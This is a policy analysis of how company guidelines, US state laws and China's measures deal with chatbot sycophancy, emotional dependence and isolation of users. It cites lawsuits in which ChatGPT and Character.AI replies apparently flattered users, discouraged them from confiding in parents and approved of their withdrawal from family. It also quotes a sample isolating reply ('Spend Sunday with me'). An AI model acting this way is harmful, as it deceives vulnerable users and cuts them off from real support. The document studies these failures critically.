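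Broad values give less guidance in a case like Zane Shamblin's. When ChatGPT told him to contact his mother only when he decided to, it respected his agency, at least on the surface. A reply based on care would have encouraged him to send her a birthday message. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Deciding whether to encourage someone to see their family is often difficult.

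Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic also describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive. The constitution mostly sets out principles on this subject and has no specific rule about criticizing a user's relatives.

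The reflection test is a better standard than a thumbs-up, which users give before they see the consequences. But writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In March and April 2026, after the constitution came out, Anthropic's own classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's relationship guidance.

### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. Until then, the tests in this area had covered suicide and self-harm. This was a change from April 2025, when an update reached users without any release test for sycophancy.

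OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October update and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across several types of sensitive conversation. The reduction was larger in its test of emotional reliance, where unsatisfactory replies fell by 94%, from 50% of replies to 3%.

A single score for emotional reliance can also hide a problem. ChatGPT could pass by reminding a user that it is a program, then agree that his mother is controlling. To check whether its models follow the section on real-world ties, OpenAI would need separate scores for approving of users' withdrawal from other people and for siding against relatives. It would also need to test late in long conversations, where the company has said its safeguards can weaken.

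OpenAI can also decide who gets an improvement. On the day of the rewrite, it made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. That model may not have needed the change, but if it did, the subscribers who can chat the most did not get it.

### California's duty to refer

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* on October 13, 2025. The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

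ChatGPT seems to fit this definition. It can remember earlier conversations, and Shamblin treated it as a friend called Byte. The law exempts tools for customer service, productivity and similar work, but only if people use them for nothing else. Lawmakers left marketing out of the definition, although OpenAI could cite a California Legislature analysis of the bill that contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps that companies market as companions. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned before the signing that the bill could cover virtual assistants.

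Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that the law lacks those states' bans on manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. The law also doesn't mention isolation, dependence, flattery or a user's family, so a chatbot could comply with it and still tell a 14-year-old that her friends are worthless.

It does require referrals in a crisis. To offer a companion chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include showing a crisis line to users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Character.AI had no such notice when Juliana Peralta told its chatbot 55 times that she felt suicidal. But the duty wouldn't have applied to Joseph Ceccanti's question about a therapist unless he also mentioned suicide, and it doesn't apply to the woman who has slept badly for two months.

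Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each of Juliana's 55 messages as a separate violation, the minimum would be $55,000, though the law came too late for her case.

From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis notices they issued in the previous year. Like OpenAI's count of referrals in Raine's case, this number will be hard to interpret without knowing how often users needed a notice.

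### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) passed the Senate 43 to 5 on March 6 and the House 74 to 21 on March 11. The governor signed it later that month, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Washington's definition is broader than California's because it requires only that a chatbot give human-like responses and be able to sustain a relationship, not that it be capable of meeting social needs. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions, but the only assistants the law's text exempts are stand-alone voice devices that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. IAPP's *A view from DC* predicts that the law will reach many companies as their chatbots become more conversational. The law almost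 certainly covers ChatGPT.

If a company knows that a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". The list includes:

- "outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends", or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults
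- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use
- acting lonely, guilty or abandoned when a user wants to leave
- imitating a romantic relationship

Several replies in the lawsuits fit this list closely. ChatGPT advised Raine not to confide in his mother for now, and a Character.AI character discouraged J.F. from showing his parents his injuries. But Shamblin and Alice Carrier were adults, so the list wouldn't have covered either of them.

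The word "designed" could narrow the ban. If training on users' ratings taught a chatbot to approve of withdrawal from other people, its maker could argue that nobody "designed" those replies to isolate anyone. A court might answer that lawmakers cared about what the chatbot wrote, since they listed "outputs" and required measures to prevent them. If courts accept the maker's argument, the ban will miss much of the behavior that training on ratings could produce.

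Before the bill passed, Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticized its definitions and requirements as vague. The criticism is fair for phrases like "excessive praise", which companies and courts could interpret very differently. But a precise list of forbidden sentences would be easy to evade, because a chatbot can discourage a teenager from seeing friends without using any of them.

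Washington's duty to refer applies to users of all ages. It resembles California's and also covers eating disorders, and companies must publish how many referrals they made in the previous year. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, which lets people sue over injury to their business or property. A claim over an unwanted subscription would fit that requirement better than a claim over a lost friendship.

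MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states that had enacted such laws by mid-2026. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill in June, four months before the state's attorney general sued OpenAI.

### China's rules on dependence and real relationships

Five Chinese agencies issued measures on human-like interactive AI on April 10, 2026. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they took effect on July 15. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

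When China published draft measures in December 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether they would cover only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots. The final version exempts work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A Chinese general assistant that comforts the same user every night might therefore be covered, even if most people use it for work. ChatGPT probably isn't covered, because the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

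Article 8 contains the most relevant ban. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. This closely matches how sycophancy could crowd out other support, and the ban protects adults as well as minors. But a regulator may have to show both dependence and damage, which is difficult because loneliness can cause heavy chatbot use as well as result from it.

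Under Article 13, a chatbot must calm users who show extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This second requirement resembles the alerts that Shamblin's parents want from OpenAI, and it carries the same risks of false alarms and of contacting an abusive relative.

Providers that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. A large company could easily afford that, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

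| Rule | Approving of withdrawal | Siding against family | Failing to refer | Claiming to be the only one who understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Discouraged | Probably covered by advice on relationships | Covered for distress, with extra guidance for teenagers | Discouraged as a source of reliance |
| Claude's constitution | Discouraged as fostering isolation | No specific rule | Encourages other support | Discouraged if it fosters unhealthy reliance |
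| California | No rule | No rule | Suicide and self-harm only | No rule |
| Washington | Minors only | Minors only, if it promotes isolation | Suicide and self-harm, at any age | Minors only, if it promotes exclusive reliance |
| China | Banned if flattery causes dependence and damages relationships | Same condition | Extreme emotions and danger to life | Same condition |

### The state suits against OpenAI

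Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states share the same lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that Florida's suit raises similar concerns.

The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. This should be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can win by showing that the company misled consumers, without proving that a particular reply made a teenager stop talking to his mother. But a win would provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT crowds out other support, and OpenAI could fix some of the deception by changing its advertising.

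The states cite both sycophancy and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependence. Arizona's allegations are the closest to the behaviors in this report. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Most of the other harms alleged in the suits are more physical, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence or suicide.

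OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to company figures reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The company also said it wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

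The average is compatible with a few teenagers using ChatGPT very heavily. If 1% of them spent 3.7 hours a day on it, as Raine did by March 2025, and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would be about 14 minutes. Raine started out using it for homework, so a teenager who uses it for learning may also rely on it for support.

All the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, reported in October that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

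### One family lunch under each rule

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she can't face her family's lunch on Sunday for her grandmother's 80th birthday and plans to say she's ill. The chatbot replies, "Skip it. They only want you there for the photo. Spend Sunday with me, since I'm the one who listens."

If she is 30, neither California's law nor Washington's forbids this reply. China's might, but one reply would hardly prove that she had become dependent on the chatbot or that it had damaged her relationships. Both companies' documents discourage such replies. If she is 16 and the company knows this, Washington's law covers the case well, because the reply criticizes her family and offers the chatbot in their place.

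A milder reply would be much harder to catch: "You don't owe anyone your Sunday. Rest up." As with ChatGPT's similar advice to Shamblin, no company or court could tell from the reply alone whether it promoted isolation. A better reply, which every rule allows, would work whether she is just tired or has been avoiding everyone for a month: "You can miss a lunch. Is it just this one you're dreading, or have you been avoiding people lately?"

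She answers that her uncle hit her at the last family gathering, that he'll be there on Sunday, and that her mother told her not to make a fuss. The chatbot should now tell her to stay away. It might write, "Please don't go. If your mom might tell him where you'll be, you can keep that to yourself. Is there a teacher, doctor or relative you could tell today? If he comes near you, call 911."

If she is 16, this good advice encourages a minor to withhold information from a parent, which is on Washington's list. The list's phrase "parents or other trusted adults" implies that every parent is trustworthy. OpenAI's principles for teenagers are more flexible because they let ChatGPT suggest another trusted adult or a professional.

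A court would probably protect the advice, because Washington's ban applies to techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and this reply sends her to someone else. But a company that wants to avoid lawsuits might not rely on that argument. It could install a filter that replaces any suggestion of keeping something from a parent with "Talk to your mom about how you feel," which would send the girl back to the person who told her to keep quiet.

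A company could reduce this risk by having its filter check whether the reply directs the user to another person who can help. "Don't tell your mom, tell your teacher" would pass, but "Don't tell your mom, tell me" wouldn't. The check would sometimes fail, since a user may name an untrustworthy adult, but it would separate most good advice from most attempts to isolate the user.

### Whether any rule reaches the training signal

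Most of these rules apply to what a chatbot writes, but the cause may be the reward it is trained on. A company could comply by filtering replies while still rewarding the model for approving of a user's withdrawal from other people. The model might then learn to discourage contact with them more politely. Similarly, in simulations by Williams and colleagues, the booking chatbot switched to a milder tactic when the team filtered its training data.

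The companies' own documents come closest to covering training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, applies some of its commitments to the company's intentions in training, including the commitment not to optimize for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. But a thumbs-up measures neither revenue nor time on the site, so OpenAI could keep that commitment and still train on ratings. Anthropic says it uses Claude's constitution to create and grade training data, which could counteract a reward for flattery if the graders recognize the flattery.

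California's law doesn't regulate training. A lawyer could argue that "reasonable measures" in Washington's law include dropping a training reward that encourages isolation, but the law doesn't require a company to check whether it has one.

China's measures go further. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, and they must use techniques such as adversarial training to make replies safer. But a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings can truthfully say its goal is to satisfy users, so this ban has the same weakness as the word "designed" in Washington's measure.

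Providers in China also need a user's separate consent before they train on sensitive personal information from conversations. This could keep many ratings of replies about depression or abuse out of training, but it might also skew the ratings that remain. If 2% of users would reward a harmful reply and all of them consent because they adore the chatbot, while only a fifth of the other users consent, the 2% would make up about 9% of the people whose ratings the company uses.

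Chinese providers have to report on how they process training data when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users. A regulator could use that report to ask for a comparison of two versions of the model, one trained with user ratings and one without, showing how often each produces advice to skip a family lunch. OpenAI already tests training changes separately before it combines them, so a similar requirement in the United States might not add much work for it.
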